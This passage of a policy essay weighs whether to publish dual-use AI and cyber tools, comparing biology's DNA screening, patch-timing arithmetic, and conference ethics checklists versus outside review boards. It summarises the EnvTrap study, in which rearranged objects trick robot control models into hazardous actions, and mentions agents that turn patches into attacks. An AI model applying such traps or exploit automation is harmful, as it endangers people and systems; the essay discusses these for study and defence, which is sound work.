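| How does the fix spread? | Many programs update themselves, but old equipment may not | Vaccines have to reach people one at a time |
| How bad could misuse be? | Large losses, and sometimes deaths | In the worst case, a pandemic |

The second row favours publishing biology more than people might expect, because someone who knows how to make a virus still has to make it, and a DNA supplier may refuse the order. An attacker with a cyber framework can start immediately. But biology's extra barriers are incomplete. Harvard Medical School says recipients of federal grants will have to buy DNA from compliant suppliers by 13 July 2027, but Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy leaves out other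 buyers.

The last row can outweigh the rest. To use invented figures, suppose a cyber range has a 1% chance of causing an extra $10 million of damage, and a question set has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100,000 for the range and $10 million for the question set, which is 100 times larger even though the question set is 10,000 times less likely to cause harm. A careful biologist may therefore withhold something that would almost certainly do no damage.

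But a sandbox's subject does not settle which precedent applies. The DNA-screening study was about biology, yet the software precedent could still apply to part of it, because a few companies could patch the weakness for all of their customers. The reverse can happen in computing. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of drone attacks on airports and oil facilities, which have no cheap defence because a drone can approach so many points from so many directions. Persuasive lies found by a simulator are similarly hard to defend against.

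Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, as with Grover's detector. Publishing a list of the alarms in a cyber range helps attackers avoid them as well as helping defenders copy them. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those first or more widely. For a cyber range, that could mean publishing detection rules for the attacks that agents used months before publishing the range.

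### A patch can also help attackers

Software researchers are comfortable publishing partly because patches arrive quickly. Quick patches help less when attackers have systems like exploit_agent, which automatically turn a patch into an attack.

A simple model shows how much the change matters. Suppose half of the organisations that use a program install a patch within 30 days, half of the remainder within the next 30, and so on. The share still exposed after *t* days is

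E(t) = 2^(−t/30)

The same patch protects fewer organisations in time when attackers work faster. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, half of the organisations are still exposed when it is ready. If they need a week, 85% are still exposed, and if they need one day, about 98% are.

A team that publishes a range as soon as patches exist is assuming that attackers are as slow as they used to be. In this model it would take about 100 days for 90% of organisations to install the patch, so a more cautious team would wait at least that long. But the delay stops only attackers who cannot work backwards from the patch, because the others already have the attack on the first day.

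AI also helps defenders find flaws and write patches, but it does less to help a hospital that has to test an update before installing it on a scanner. Cybersecurity is therefore becoming more like biology, in that the slowest step is getting protection to everyone who needs it. This step still tends to be much faster for software than for a new disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, even with an extraordinary effort.

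The speed of attacks is a stronger reason to be cautious about agent frameworks, because attackers can reuse them on each new flaw before most organisations have installed the patch.

### Checklists instead of review boards

AI researchers have no counterpart to the national body for pathogen research. Universities have ethics boards, but these mainly protect the people who take part in a study and usually aren't responsible for judging whether a published tool could hurt anyone else. Security conferences ask authors about ethics, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors fill in a checklist at the end of each paper.

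One item covers the safeguards authors have put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, not cyber ranges or attacking agents. Authors decide whether the item applies, and answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk. Under the guidelines, authors need only make a good-faith effort, and many papers are recognized as not needing safeguards.

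In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) answered "N/A". They had trained an attacking program to play a game against 80 people recruited online. In each of 40 rounds, the program attacked one of six points in an imaginary cloud network and the person chose one to protect. The attack succeeded if the two choices differed. The researchers published the code under the MIT licence and explained that the attacker was a small program on an invented network.

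Their answer seems right, since the attacker contains no information about real computers. But they relied on their own judgement alone when they released it, while a university board reviewed the risk to people who were paid $3 to $5 to play a harmless game. The authors also withheld the raw records of play because of the board's protocol.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" to the same item in *EnvTrap*. They showed that an attacker can make a robot cause an accident just by rearranging objects before it starts work. If the robot has to clear a desk, for example, the attacker could rest something heavy on an object it will move. Such traps led five robot control models to act hazardously 83.4% of the time on average. The researchers published code and data, and cited usage guidelines that restrict the material to defensive research.

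Those guidelines cannot stop anyone who ignores them. A better argument for the release is that the authors also built a defence, which cut the rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points in simulation. An attacker would also need to reach the room, and could probably think of many of the traps without help. The release may well be reasonable, but the "Yes" on the checklist is weak evidence that it is.

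The two papers gave opposite answers, but the code for both is online. The answers show that a checklist records a decision the authors have already made, not that the authors were careless. A conference can reject a paper, but the code may be public before a reviewer sees the paper. Under the pathogen policy, by contrast, the review comes before the experiment, and the agency can withhold the money. For journals, that policy only recommends that editors consider stricter review of risky manuscripts.

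### Would outside review help or get in the way?

Supporters of outside review can point out that authors have an interest in quick, open release because it wins them citations. Even careful authors may know a lot about models and little about how criminals work. Reviewers from a bank or a hospital might see a use for a tool that its developers missed. A shared board would also weaken the unilateralist's curse, since one optimistic team could no longer decide for all the teams that use it.

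An AI conference could borrow some features of the pathogen policy, such as random audits, without creating a national body. Suppose a conference accepts 5,000 papers and 200 of them release something that could help an attacker. An audit of a random quarter would cover 1,250 papers but only about 50 of the 200. Audits might make authors answer more carefully, but they would be a poor way to find dangerous releases. The conference would do better to require review for a few kinds of release, such as an agent that can attack any system the user names, working attacks on unpatched flaws, or expert answers to dangerous laboratory questions.

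The case against review is that delay hurts defenders, and there is good evidence for this from biology. The H5N1 halt was planned for 90 days and lasted about a year. The experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) fear that limits on well-regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In cybersecurity, even 90 days would be long, because models improve so quickly that attackers would have noticeably better ones by the time a test reached defenders.

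The total harm from delay depends on how many harmless releases go to review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers propose 100 sandboxes a year, two of which would each cause $5 million of harm. Each review takes three months, and reviewing all 100 stops one of the two harmful releases. This saves $5 million but delays 98 useful releases by a total of 294 months, so it is worth doing only if each month of delay to a release costs defenders less than about $17,000. If clear criteria send only ten sandboxes to review, including both harmful ones, the delay to useful releases falls to 24 months in total and the break-even cost rises to about $208,000 a month. Vague definitions worry even scientists who favour oversight because they can send more harmless work to review.

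A board would also need members who understand both AI agents and attacks but have no stake in the outcome, and many people with that expertise work for AI companies or compete with the applicants. It could start by giving confidential advice within two weeks, without the power to forbid anything. Teams would learn about risks they had overlooked, and the board would collect the first real figures on how often outsiders disagree with authors.

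No such board would have seen ARTEX, because its developer posted it on GitHub and, as far as anyone has reported, had no grant, university affiliation or conference paper. The pathogen policy has the same gap, since it binds institutions that take federal money and can only encourage others to follow it. For now, though, a private laboratory needs far more equipment than a programmer does.
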